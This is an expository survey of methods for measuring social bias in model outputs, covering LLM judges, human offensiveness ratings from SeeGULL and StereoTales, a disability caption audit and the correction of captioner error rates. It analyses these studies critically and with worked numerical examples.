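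### Narrower labels in GENRES

A judge can also help measure bias without deciding what a stereotype is. *From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025) introduced GENRES, a benchmark in which a vision-language model receives a generated picture and a scenario, then writes a story about a man and a woman. For three of the benchmark's eight measures, a judge reads the story and decides which character has higher status, whether each character has both strengths and weaknesses, and who the main character is. The benchmark measures bias as the difference between the results for male and female characters.

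Two women and two men labelled 100 of the stories under the same instructions as the judges. Xu and Wang treated the majority label as correct. The table gives the agreement among the four people (Fleiss' kappa, which works for more than two raters), then each judge's accuracy and Cohen's kappa with the majority label.

| Label | Agreement among people | GLM-4-9B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
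| Higher status | 0.71 | 82% / 0.68 | 86% / 0.73 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | 0.71 | 78% / 0.61 | 80% / 0.78 |
| Main character | 0.68 | 70% / 0.53 | 69% / 0.51 |

Both judges did worst at identifying the main character. People agreed on this label almost as often as on the other two, so unclear stories probably don't fully explain the errors. The judges were reliable, in that their accuracy varied by only one to three percentage points over four runs, but this doesn't show that their labels were correct.

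The kappa of 0.78 reported for Mistral's labels of strengths and weaknesses is probably too high. With an accuracy of 80%, it would require chance agreement below 10%, but GLM's results for the same label imply chance agreement of about 42%.

### FABLE: how typing errors change verdicts

Even a judge that agrees well with people on clean text may change its verdict when the text contains mistakes. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* with FABLE, a benchmark of 3,822 items made by combining 42 questions with 91 pairs of names. In one item, two employees are working a double shift and one is exhausted by noon. The question is "Who lacked the stamina?", and nothing in the item reveals the answer.

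Llama 3.1 8B wrote a response to each item. The researchers chose this model because about half its responses were neutral, while other models' responses were nearly all neutral or nearly all in favour of one person. Four judges decided whether each response supported the first person, the second or neither. FABLE treats support for either person as biased and "neither" as neutral.

The judges read each response in its original form and again with five kinds of noise:

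- Typos: missing letters, swapped letters and letters from neighbouring keys.
- Informal spelling: "u" for "you", stretched words such as "noonnn", and endings such as "lol".
- Punctuation: missing punctuation marks and capital letters.
- Colloquial: the same changes as informal spelling, but with endings from other varieties of English, such as "lah".
- Combined: informal spelling, typos and missing punctuation together.

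Ryu and colleagues tested five levels of noise and considered the second-lowest level the most similar to real user text. At that level, the punctuation noise altered 16% of words and the combined noise altered 47%. The flip rate is the percentage of responses for which a judge's verdict on the noisy text differed from its verdict on the original.

| Kind of noise | Gemma 4 12B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
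|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Informal spelling | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 10.6 |
| Colloquial | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| Typos | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.0 | 10.7 |
| Combined | 1.8 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 12.3 |

The choice of judge mattered more than the kind of noise. With typos, Llama changed about nine times as many verdicts as Gemma. The changes also went mostly in one direction, from neutral to biased:

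| Judge | Typos: neutral to biased | Typos: biased to neutral | Combined: neutral to biased | Combined: biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |

Llama changed more verdicts from neutral to biased than from biased to neutral. A shortage of biased verdicts to change does not explain this, since it had judged about 1,700 of the original responses biased and 2,100 neutral. With combined noise, the share of responses it judged biased would rise from about 45% to 52%, although their meaning had not changed. For GPT-5.4, the share would barely move, and chance could explain the difference between its changes in the two directions.

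Llama's shift towards verdicts of "biased" held across repeated runs and almost all questions. Ryu and colleagues generated the combined noise three more times, and each time Llama changed between 253 and 288 verdicts to biased and three or four to neutral. In the original run, changes to biased outnumbered changes to neutral in 41 of the 42 questions and equalled them in the other.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to follow the whole response to call it neutral, but may pick a person from a surviving fragment. Llama's results also fit a simpler explanation, that the noise pushed it towards a default answer. On the original text, Llama chose the second person twice as often as the first. With combined noise, 258 of its 288 new biased verdicts went to the second person. Swapping the order of the names would help to separate the two explanations.

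Across the four judges, combined noise caused the most new biased verdicts on questions about religion (102) and disability (101), and the fewest on questions about gender (39). Each category has only six questions, and Llama and Qwen3 account for 88% of these verdicts, so the ranking may not apply to other questions or stronger judges.

FABLE tests whether verdicts are stable. It doesn't check whether the original verdict was right, or whether the person chosen is the one a stereotype would target. In the question about stamina, the names alone are not enough to identify that person.

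The items also offer a choice between two people, which captions rarely do. Captions from current models also seldom contain typos. The problem is more likely to arise when an auditor compares a model's captions with human captions or web text, which contain more mistakes. A judge like Llama could then make the human text seem more biased than it is.

### Does agreement with people make a judge valid?

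Most studies validate a judge by comparing its answers with human labels. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that this is not enough. The comparison tests convergent validity, which is whether two measures of the same thing agree. If the human labels are poor, agreement with them is weak evidence that the judge is valid.

Chehbouni and colleagues question many human labels because researchers often define their criteria loosely or not at all, and annotators interpret vague instructions differently. Judge models may then get different instructions than the annotators did. In SummEval, a widely used collection of rated summaries, people scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. Later studies had judges score one summary at a time, used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and in one case gave no definition of fluency. A judge's scores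 can correlate with people's even if they are rating different things.

A judge's measured accuracy at detecting stereotypes also depends on how researchers label the test sentences. Görge and colleagues labelled a sentence as stereotyped even if it only quoted someone else's stereotype. Researchers who labelled such sentences harmless would calculate a different accuracy from the same verdicts.

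A judge can also agree with people for the wrong reason. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that adding an apology to harmful text can lead a safety judge to classify it as harmless, which suggests that the judge relies partly on style. A stereotype judge could likewise match annotators on insulting text by reacting to rude wording, as a toxicity score does. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite studies in which verdicts changed when a text mentioned someone's identity. They argue that disagreement between people on contested subjects such as hate speech is informative, and that a single verdict hides it.

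These arguments do not show that any particular judge is invalid. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that well-designed judges could make evaluation more realistic and spare people from reading traumatic material.

Xu and Wang make a limited claim for their language model judge, presenting it as suitable for "relative model comparison". A judge that exaggerates bias equally for every model can still identify the most biased one. The comparison is unreliable if the judge makes more errors on some models' text than on others', and Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour text from their own model family.

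GENRES partly tests this reply, because two judges labelled the same stories. The table shows the status gap, in percentage points, among stories where the judge saw a difference in status. A positive number means men had higher status more often, and a negative number means women did.

| Model that wrote the stories | Judged by GLM-4-9B | Judged by Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +3.0 | −3.5 |
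| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +0.9 | −8.8 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | −1.5 | −7.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | −2.6 | −14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −3.9 | −21.8 |
| GPT-4o | −13.1 | −25.3 |

The two judges give different sizes for every gap, and they differ on whether the two Qwen models favour men or women. But they rank the six models almost identically, with only Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B swapping places. For status, the ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the individual figures, although both judges could share the same error.

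The judges' rankings are much less similar for the main character, the label on which both judges matched people least. Both judges found the largest gender gap in GPT-4o's stories, but GLM ranked Gemini's gap second largest and Mistral ranked it second smallest.

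## Human ratings of offensiveness and harm

Researchers check LLM judges against human ratings, but those ratings depend on what the raters had to decide. Studies of stereotypes ask people three different questions:

- Is the attribute present? ViSAGe's annotators ticked the attributes they could see in a picture.
- Is it a known stereotype? SeeGULL's annotators said whether they knew the belief, not whether they held it.
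- Is it offensive? SeeGULL also collected ratings of how offensive each attribute would be as a claim about a group.

Whether annotators recognise a stereotype does not determine how offensive they find it. All six annotators for each pair recognised (Greeks, proud) and (Italian, gangsters) as stereotypes, but "proud" received the lowest possible offensiveness rating and "gangsters" the highest. Only two of six recognised (Japanese, greedy), yet "greedy" scored well above the middle of the offensiveness scale. An auditor who counts every recognised stereotype as a harm would treat "proud" and "gangsters" alike.

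### Offensiveness ratings in SeeGULL

Jha and colleagues had 12,171 distinct attributes, too many to rate, so they chose the 1,800 that appeared in the most candidate pairs. These covered about 85% of the dataset. Three people rated how offensive each attribute was in a generalisation of the form "Most [group] are [attribute]". The possible ratings were −1 (not offensive), 0 (unsure), 1 (slightly offensive), 2 (somewhat offensive), 3 (moderately offensive) and 4 (extremely offensive).

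Giving "unsure" a number can make average ratings misleading. "Love vodka" received 2, −1 and −1, which average to 0, the score for "unsure", although nobody chose that rating. The scale also puts two points between "not offensive" and "slightly offensive" but only one between the other steps.

The SeeGULL paper gives conflicting locations for its raters. They were in North America according to the main text, but in India according to the appendix, which also gives an Indian pay rate. In either case, people in one part of the world rated stereotypes about every other part.

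Each rating then applies to every group paired with the attribute. "Poor" scores 2.3 whether the list links it with Colombians, Mexicans, Thais or Malaysians. This works badly for words whose meaning depends on the group. "Yellow" averages −0.33, close to harmless, but SeeGULL lists it for North Koreans, and the word has a long history as a racial insult against East Asians. Jha and colleagues say that calling Asians hardworking is not offensive by itself but becomes a problem when someone uses it to rank them against other groups.

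By these ratings, 2,995 stereotypes were entirely inoffensive and 108 were extremely offensive. Stereotypes about people from Sub-Saharan Africa were the most offensive on average, followed by those about people from the Middle East and Latin America. Stereotypes about Europeans were the least offensive.

### An offensiveness score for each nationality

ViSAGe combines these ratings with how often annotators saw each stereotype in the generated pictures. Jha and colleagues calculate a score for each nationality:

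offensiveness score = average likelihood of the group's stereotypes × average offensiveness rating of those stereotypes

The second average covers only stereotypes that annotators found in the group's pictures. The example below uses SeeGULL's ratings but invented groups and likelihoods.

| Group | Stereotype | Likelihood | Offensiveness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | poor | 0.50 | 2.33 |
| A | malnourished | 0.30 | 1.33 |
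| B | terrorist | 0.05 | 4.00 |
| B | rich | 0.35 | −1.00 |

Group A's average likelihood is 0.40 and its average rating is 1.83, so its score is 0.73. Group B's score is 0.20 × 1.50, or 0.30. Group B looks much better, even though annotators saw a terrorist in one of every 20 judgments. Multiplying by frequency makes a rare but severe stereotype count for little, and the harmless "rich" lowers the score further.

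The formula also doesn't account for which stereotype is more common. If the likelihoods for group B were swapped, with "terrorist" at 0.35 and "rich" at 0.05, the score would still be 0.30. An auditor can fix this by multiplying each attribute's rating by its own likelihood, counting harmless attributes as zero, and then averaging the results. Group B would then score 0.10 in the original case and 0.70 in the swapped one. Auditors would still need to count severe attributes separately, because a score as low as 0.10 could lead them to overlook "terrorist".

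ViSAGe found that depictions of people from Africa, South America and South East Asia were the most offensive. The five nationalities with the most offensive depictions were Jordanian, Uruguayan, Gabonese, Laotian and Albanian, and the five with the least offensive were Australian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Nepalese. Many groups have only a few visible stereotypes on the list, so one or two words can determine a group's rank.

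The raters judged how offensive words were as statements about a whole group, and other people marked which of those words applied to each image. Nobody rated the offensiveness of the images themselves. Someone might mark an image "poor" only because the person in it wore a plain shirt, but that label gets the same offensiveness score, 2.33, as the claim that most people in a country are poor. Applying the scores to captions is more reasonable because captions contain the word itself, but a caption such as "a poor man sells fruit" still describes one man rather than a whole group.

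### StereoTales: from stories to associations

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge associations that models had produced, instead of words from an existing list. The study uses stories, but an auditor could apply most of its steps to captions.

Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character and one situation, such as going to a job interview. Giskard, the company where most of the researchers work, gives "a non-binary person" and "a person with a low income" as examples of the characters. The 19 attributes, such as age, religion and housing, had 79 possible values in total. Combining each value with each of 36 situations made 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages, and 23 models wrote a story of about 200 words for each prompt in each language, producing about 650,000 stories.

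The models were prompted for details of the character's background, such as religion, education and immigration status, so they had to invent traits that a captioning model could leave out.

Three small language models then labeled the character's 19 attributes in every story. The software recorded the majority answer, or "unknown" if the models disagreed or found no evidence. The researchers checked 30 English and French stories by hand. The software's answers contradicted theirs on 4.8% of attributes and were "unknown" on another 8.7% where the researchers had found a value. They did not check the other eight languages.

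To find associations, Le Jeune and colleagues compared how often a trait appeared with and without a given starting attribute. They kept pairs that passed a significance test, corrected for the number of comparisons, and had a lift of at least 2:

lift(a, b) = share of characters with attribute a who have trait b / share of all characters who have trait b

If 8% of all characters work in finance or law but 24% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. A lift of 2 is impossible for any trait that more than half of all characters have, because no group's share can exceed 100%. If 60% of characters were men, the lift would be only 1.67 even if every builder were a man. The threshold therefore misses stereotypes that match a model's usual choice. The test also looks only for traits that appear too often, so it doesn't detect missing ones.

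With this procedure, the researchers found 784 associations when they pooled the languages and 1,469 when they tested each language separately. Many appeared in both analyses, so the total was 1,580 distinct associations.

### What 247 people considered harmful

Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate the associations. Each person judged 50, so each association had about eight ratings. The raters saw only the association, not the stories, and answered two questions: whether it reinforces a harmful stereotype, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and whether the pattern is common in the real world. (One appendix describes the scale as running from "not acceptable" to "fully acceptable", but the instructions and the results fit the harm question.)

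Asking raters both how harmful a link is and whether it is real keeps the two judgments separate. The link from farm work to illiteracy had the highest average harm rating, 4.62, although most raters thought the pattern was real. The link from finance and law to being Jewish averaged 3.71, and most raters thought it was not real.

The harm question still combines whether an association is a stereotype with whether it is harmful, which may explain some odd results. A link between being a child and being homeless scored only 1.57, perhaps because people don't think of homelessness as a stereotype of children. A link between living in a city and having no children scored 4.29.

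An association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4, which usually means that at least half of its raters agreed. Le Jeune and colleagues call this threshold conservative, but with so few raters, chance can affect the result. If 40% of the British public would call an association harmful, a random panel of seven would still produce a majority for "harmful" 29% of the time. Since most associations fall below the threshold, chance could wrongly add more associations to the harmful total than it wrongly removes.

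By this standard, 15% of the associations, or roughly 240, were harmful. The percentage of stories containing a harmful stereotype may be different.

### Differences between models and languages

Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and about 200 benign ones. Some of these models score almost perfectly on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of bias. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models that users prefer in public comparisons did slightly worse.

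A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the 23 models (an appendix gives 20%). All 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. Twelve made characters in business, finance or law disproportionately Jewish, and three disproportionately gave women administrative jobs. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that shared training data is the likely source.

They also tried two instructions on a smaller set of prompts. Asking for "fairness and objectivity" left the number of harmful associations at 94. Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced it to 81, but this drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

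The language of the prompt changed which stereotypes appeared. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. For example, English stories often portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared mainly in languages spoken in developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch had similar sets of harmful associations.

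Some of this variety may be due to small samples. For each model and language, only 36 stories start from any one attribute value. If an association were equally strong in all ten languages but passed the test only 20% of the time, it would appear in two languages on average.

Comparing totals gives better evidence because it does not depend on any single association. Le Jeune and colleagues listed minorities for each language in advance and checked whether models produced more harmful associations about them in that language than in others. The models did so for Latin Americans in English, Jews and sub-Saharan Africans in French, and people from the Middle East in Dutch. Many other comparisons showed no clear difference.

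Christians were an exception, as models produced more harmful associations about them in the seven languages where Christianity is the majority religion. This is probably because the stories used "Christian" for a particular kind of person. In English, 46% of Christian characters came from Latin America and 78% had low incomes, so a stereotype about poor immigrants appeared as one about religion. Auditing captions by comparing two attributes at a time could lead to the same mistake.

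### Where models rate harm differently

The 23 models also rated all 1,580 associations, following the same instructions as the human raters. The average model rating and the average human rating had a rank correlation of 0.62 and a Pearson correlation of 0.64. For individual models, the Pearson correlation ranged from 0.46 (Grok 4) to 0.59.

These figures understate the agreement because the human averages are noisy. Ratings of the same association had a standard deviation of about 1.0, while the averages for different associations had a standard deviation of only 0.59. With 7.9 raters per association, chance contributes about 0.13 (1.0² / 7.9) of the averages' total variance of 0.35 (0.59²). Even a judge that knew the British public's true average opinion would therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.8 with this panel.

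On the five-point scale, models rated associations 0.13 to 0.31 points less harmful than people did when the associations involved age, marital status, politics, education, city or country life, employment, income, religion or immigration. For gender, the models' ratings were 0.12 points higher than people's. Models from different companies showed the same pattern after the researchers adjusted for how strict each model was overall.

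The gaps are small, but they affect education, employment and income, which are among the attributes with the most harmful associations. A developer who asks a model to remove harmful stereotypes from its own text may therefore get the least help with these attributes. The human raters were British, however, and the gaps could differ with another panel.

### What averages and majority votes hide

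SeeGULL's individual ratings show how much a summary can conceal:

| Attribute | Three ratings | Average | Majority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 2, 3, 1 | 2.00 | Offensive |
| uncivilized | −1, 4, 3 | 2.00 | Offensive |
| nazi | 2, −1, 4 | 1.67 | Offensive |
| black | −1, 4, −1 | 0.67 | Not offensive |

"Rude" and "uncivilized" have the same average rating, but the raters roughly agreed about "rude" and were sharply divided about "uncivilized". For "black", a majority vote discards the rating of the one person who found the generalisation extremely offensive. That person may have misread the question or known something the other two did not. Three ratings are too few to tell which, but an auditor who keeps them can see the disagreement and look into it.

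A majority vote is riskier when few raters belong to the group being described. Of the StereoTales raters, 89.9% were White and 4.0% were Black. If the associations were spread evenly among the raters, about 70% of them would have had no Black rater, including many about sub-Saharan Africans. A single Black rater would rarely have changed the median.

### How much the rater's country matters

People who share a language can disagree about which stereotypes exist. *SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) extended SeeGULL to 20 languages, with annotators in 23 countries. Annotators in Portugal and Brazil judged the same 1,138 pairs in Portuguese. In Portugal, at least two of three annotators recognised 45.4% of the pairs as stereotypes, compared with 74.6% in Brazil. All three annotators in Portugal recognised (Crimeans, thieves) as a stereotype, but none in Brazil did.

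Bhutani and colleagues also collected offensiveness ratings from speakers of each language. About 22% of the Italian and Swahili stereotypes were rated at least "somewhat offensive", compared with 2.7% of the Korean ones and 1.8% of the Hindi ones. Each language has its own list of stereotypes and its own raters, so the low Hindi figure may mean that Hindi speakers are harder to offend or that the Hindi list is milder.

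In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to each rate 40 English social media comments for offensiveness. Ratings differed significantly between regions, even after the researchers accounted for gender, age and socio-economic status. Giving people a definition of "offensive" did not remove the differences.

The participants also completed a questionnaire about their moral values. These values, especially concern for preventing suffering and for purity, predicted the ratings far better than region did. Two people from the same country may therefore disagree more than two typical people from different countries. Davani and colleagues chose half of the comments to provoke disagreement, which probably exaggerates both effects, and captions are usually much milder.

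The study is evidence against treating one country's ratings as universal. It also suggests that adding countries is not enough if the raters in each one hold similar values.

### The case for a uniform panel

Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately chose raters from a single country. They argue that raters from cultures with opposing views would give polarised answers that "dilute rather than enhance the signal", while a uniform panel provides a consistent reference point. They also argue that most companies already align their models with broadly Western values. They do not present the British ratings as moral truth.

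This defence is strongest for comparing models, because the same panel judged every model's associations, so Gemini 3 Flash's 45 and MiniMax M2.5's 20 were measured by the same standard. It is weaker for deciding what is harmful. If Indian and British raters consistently disagree about an association, that disagreement is a finding, and averaging over both groups is only one way to report it. Ratings also varied within the British panel (standard deviation 1.0).

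Le Jeune and colleagues accept that British raters may miss stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise, and they conclude that their counts are lower bounds. That holds only if the raters seldom flagged associations that people elsewhere would consider harmless. The link between city life and having no children might be one such association.

StereoTales releases its associations and rating software, so others can repeat the study with a different panel. New raters could change the harm labels but could not add missing attributes. For example, StereoTales has no separate category for caste, so Indian raters would have no associations about caste to judge.

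### The case for raters from the groups described

The people a caption describes bear much of the harm and may notice an insult that others miss. Suppose 80% of Mexican raters and 20% of other raters think captions that call Mexican market sellers "poor" are harmful. On a panel that is 10% Mexican, only 26% would call these captions harmful (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%), so the panel would label them harmless by majority vote.

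People may not know every stereotype about their own group. In each region that Jha and colleagues compared for SeeGULL, at least 10% of the stereotypes were familiar only to people who had left the region, such as (Indian, smell bad) in South Asia. Mexican raters living in Mexico might likewise miss stereotypes that Mexican Americans often hear. Members of a group also differ in their values, so three of them cannot represent the whole group.

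An auditor could ask people in Mexico, people of Mexican origin abroad and people with no connection to the country to rate the market seller's caption, with enough raters in each group to measure disagreement within it. Reporting the three results separately would keep the 80% visible. The auditor would still have to decide whether one group's objection is enough to call the caption harmful.

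## Where the methods disagree and what captions leave out

Most studies use one or two detectors, which makes it hard to tell how much a result depends on the method. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, from January 2026, scored the same captions in seven ways. Some models did very badly on one score and almost perfectly on another.

### Seven scores for the same captions

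The audit gave fifteen models the 200 generated pictures in PAIRS, a collection made by Fraser and Kiritchenko. Each model received ten prompts about each picture and so wrote 2,000 captions. The neutral prompt was "Describe the person in the image." The other nine also told the model to consider that the person may have a certain kind of disability, such as a hearing impairment or a mental health disorder. The researchers compared each model's 1,800 disability captions with its neutral captions of the same pictures.

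Software measured sentiment with VADER, regard, and length. For each measure, the audit reports the share of pairs in which the disability caption was at least 5% worse, counting a longer caption as worse. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, then compared the two captions and looked for four things:

- Interpretation: speculation about the person's abilities, feelings or limitations.
- Stereotype: words such as "brave" or "inspiring", used only because of the disability.
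- Framing: pity, or reducing the person to the disability.
- Abstention: declining to describe the person.

The table gives the percentage of pairs for three of the models.

| Score | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 4B | Aya Vision (open version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment fell | 86.3 | 63.0 | 46.1 |
| Regard fell | 79.1 | 76.7 | 91.7 |
| Caption grew longer | 42.4 | 70.7 | 92.6 |
| Interpretation | 2.7 | 94.3 | 75.3 |
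| Stereotype | 0.0 | 0.3 | 10.3 |
| Framing | 0.0 | 1.2 | 13.8 |
| Abstention | 41.7 | 0.2 | 12.3 |

GPT-4o had the worst sentiment result of all 15 models and the best stereotype result. Its abstentions explain part of this contrast. A refusal with a short apology avoids stereotyped words such as "inspiring", but it also contains few positive words, so it probably counts as a fall in sentiment. If every abstention counted this way, abstentions would make up nearly half of the 86.3% of cases where sentiment fell.

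That figure is also doubtful because an appendix gives 29.4% for the same model, measure and threshold. The appendix figures for regard and length match the main results, so one of the two sentiment figures is probably wrong.

Gemma's results differ for another reason, the judge's narrow definition of a stereotype. One of Gemma's captions described a woman in round glasses and interpreted her upright posture as a way of coping with poor sight. The judge marked this as interpretation and framing but not as a stereotype. Most definitions would call it a stereotype, because the caption attributes a trait to the woman based on an assumed disability. Gemma's rate of 0.3% is therefore weak evidence that it avoids stereotyping disabled people.

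### Falls that chance would produce

The 5% rule counts only falls in sentiment scores. Suppose a model's scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and mentioning a disability has no effect on them. If the scores follow a bell curve and the two captions in a pair vary independently, the second will score at least 5% lower than the first in about 45% of pairs. It will score at least 5% higher about as often. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the second caption will still score at least 5% lower in about 36% of pairs.

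Eight of the 15 models had sentiment figures below 45%, so their results may reflect only ordinary variation. The audit's significance tests also give little support to its conclusion that sentiment generally declined. Judging by the signs of the reported effects, positive sentiment rose on average for eight models, fell for four and barely changed for three. The evidence for a decline in regard is stronger, because regard fell in 59% to 92% of pairs, depending on the model, and average regard got worse for every model.

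The researchers switched off random sampling for the main results, so the same prompt should produce the same caption. But almost any change to a prompt can change the caption, so a fairer baseline would be a prompt with an irrelevant addition, such as "considering they may have a sister". The auditor could also subtract rises from falls, as Eloundou and colleagues did with reverse stereotypes.

### What the prompt supplies

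The disability prompts tell the model to consider a disability, so a model that mentions one in its caption is following instructions. In one pair, Mistral Small 3.1 first described a young man in overalls. When told that he might have a hearing impairment, it wrote that nothing in the picture suggested one and that hearing loss is not always visible. The second caption was careful and accurate, but its positive sentiment score was 0.032, compared with 0.189 for the first.

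In another pair, the prompt mentioned mental health and behavioural disorders, and a model suggested that a woman sweeping a floor might have obsessive-compulsive disorder. The score for negative regard rose from 0.022 to 0.969. Both pairs count as declines, but only the caption about the woman sweeping contains a stereotype.

The prompts also tend to lengthen captions. Grok 4's description of a woman reading in a library grew from 94 to 929 words when the prompt mentioned mental health. The longer version discussed anxiety, depression, autism and other conditions in turn, but explicitly presented the analysis as hypothetical.

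Adding an instruction to be factual and neutral and to avoid assumptions removed much of the speculation. Gemma's interpretation rate fell from 94.3% to 31.9%, and Aya Vision's fell from 75.3% to 11.6%. The stereotype rate fell to nearly zero in every model. GPT-4o still abstained in 40.9% of pairs.

The audit therefore measures how models respond when a user raises the possibility of a disability, as someone might when asking for a description of a friend. Its rates do not indicate how often models stereotype disabled people when the prompt does not mention disability.

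### A judge that cannot see the picture

The judge received only the two captions, and its instructions made the neutral caption its "only factual reference". It could check whether the disability caption added a claim, but not whether the claim was true. If the neutral caption overlooked a hearing aid and the disability caption mentioned it, the judge could mistake this accurate detail for speculation. If both captions called a woman "nurturing", the judge would find no difference to report.

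Even so, the judge agreed closely with people. For stereotypes, Cohen's kappa was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.87 for GPT-4.1, which the researchers tested as an alternative. For interpretation, the values were 0.72 and 0.76. But the two human annotators followed much the same instructions as the judge and also used the neutral caption for comparison. The agreement therefore shows that the judge applied the rules much as people did, but not that the rules can separate true claims from false ones.

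The check also covered only 120 captions from five open models, all written after prompts about vision impairment, so it gives no direct evidence about GPT-4o or mental health. The audit's abstract describes the annotators as having lived experience of disability. According to the appendix, one had worked with accessibility technology and the other was a sighted language-processing practitioner.

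The sample of 120 captions probably contained more stereotypes than usual. Qwen's accuracy of 96% and kappa of 0.83 imply that about 14% of the sample, or 16 captions, contained one, while the judge found stereotypes in only 2.6% of pairs in the full results for vision impairment. An accuracy of 96% means about five mistakes. If all five were missed stereotypes, the judge found only 11 of the 16.

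### Different tasks, different levels of stereotyping

A model's measured bias can change even more when the task changes. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models about 45,000 text-only prompts covering seven tasks and nine kinds of identity, including gender, race, caste and accent. Their stereotype score is the number of stereotyped choices divided by the number of prompts the model answered.

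| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Grok 4.1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide who gets a role or resource | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Write a longer text | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Complete a sentence | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Fill in a blank with a group | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Choose how a story continues | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
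| Assign two people to roles | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.96 |

An auditor who tested Claude Haiku 4.5 only on plausible sentences would conclude that it usually resists stereotypes, but sentence completion would lead to the opposite conclusion.

Kumar and colleagues argue that safety training teaches models to avoid stereotypes when a question is obviously a test of bias, but leaves the underlying associations in place. Their results only partly support this. They class the first two tasks in the table as explicit tests and the last four as implicit, and only three of the seven models had a higher average on the implicit tasks. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.85 on the explicit tasks and 0.47 on the implicit ones.

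The scores are also hard to compare across tasks. Kumar and colleagues treat 0.5 as neutral, but a model that picked one of the three story continuations at random would score 0.33. They also come close to asking for a stereotype in some prompts. In the role task, for example, they tell the model to decide "based on common societal perceptions". The study gives strong evidence that the task affects the scores, but weaker evidence about why.

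It also found that models refused to fill in a group's name more often when the description was negative than when it was positive. For prompts about caste, they refused 8.7% of the negative ones and 1.0% of the positive ones. When they did answer, they nearly always chose the group that fit the stereotype. A model might therefore refuse to link a low caste with "polluted" but still link Brahmins, a high caste, with "pure".

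These results may not carry over to pictures, but they are a reason not to infer a model's captioning behaviour from a multiple-choice test. An auditor should test the model with the prompt that will produce the real captions.

### The captioning model as a measuring instrument

When an auditor uses captions to study an image generator, the captioning model's errors affect the results, and those errors can differ between groups. ViSAGe's "cow" and "elephant" matches for Indians were probably errors of this kind.

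In an invented example, a generator makes 1,000 pictures of each of two groups, A and B, and 10% of the pictures of each group show torn clothes. The captioning model mentions torn clothes in 80% of the pictures that show them. It also wrongly mentions them in 2% of the other pictures of group A and 12% of the other pictures of group B.

reported share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

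| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that show torn clothes | 100 | 100 |
| Correct mentions | 80 | 80 |
| False mentions | 18 | 108 |
| Reported share | 9.8% | 18.8% |

The generator treated the groups identically, but the captions mention torn clothes almost twice as often for group B. Generating more pictures would only make the wrong result look more certain.

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, used the same equation to study classifiers that label the gender of generated faces. They compared the classifiers' results with human labels for thousands of pictures. A classifier with an accuracy of about 97% still misstated the share of one gender by 5% of its true value, an error larger than some of the fairness improvements reported in earlier studies. Correcting for the classifier's known error rates reduced the error to 0.6%.

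The formula for correcting a classifier's results also works for captions. For group B, it gives (0.188 − 0.12) / (0.80 − 0.12), or 10%, which is correct. Using the average false-positive rate of 7% instead of each group's own rate would give corrected shares of 3.8% for group A and 16.2% for group B. The false disparity would grow from about twofold to more than fourfold.

### Checking the captions by group

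People can measure these error rates by labeling a random sample of pictures from each group without seeing the captions. In the example, if 300 pictures from each group showed no torn clothes, the captions would still mention them about six times for group A and 36 times for group B, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A single figure for both groups could hide the problem. The captions in the example are right about torn clothes in 96.2% of the pictures of group A and 87.2% of those of group B, which averages 91.7%. Published checks often report an overall figure of this kind. *ContextBias* (2026), which compared automatic labels with human ones on 1,200 generated pictures, reports an overall kappa of 0.82. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), which studies objects in generated pictures, reports that a person agreed with 92.3% of the automatic labels. Neither figure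 shows whether the errors were evenly spread.

An automatic judge can be much more accurate on images from some generators than from others. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), the judge was right about 92.7% of the time for open models but only 69.5% for proprietary ones, so the researchers used human labels for their main results. They suggest that the open models' images were easier to judge because they were more often neutral.

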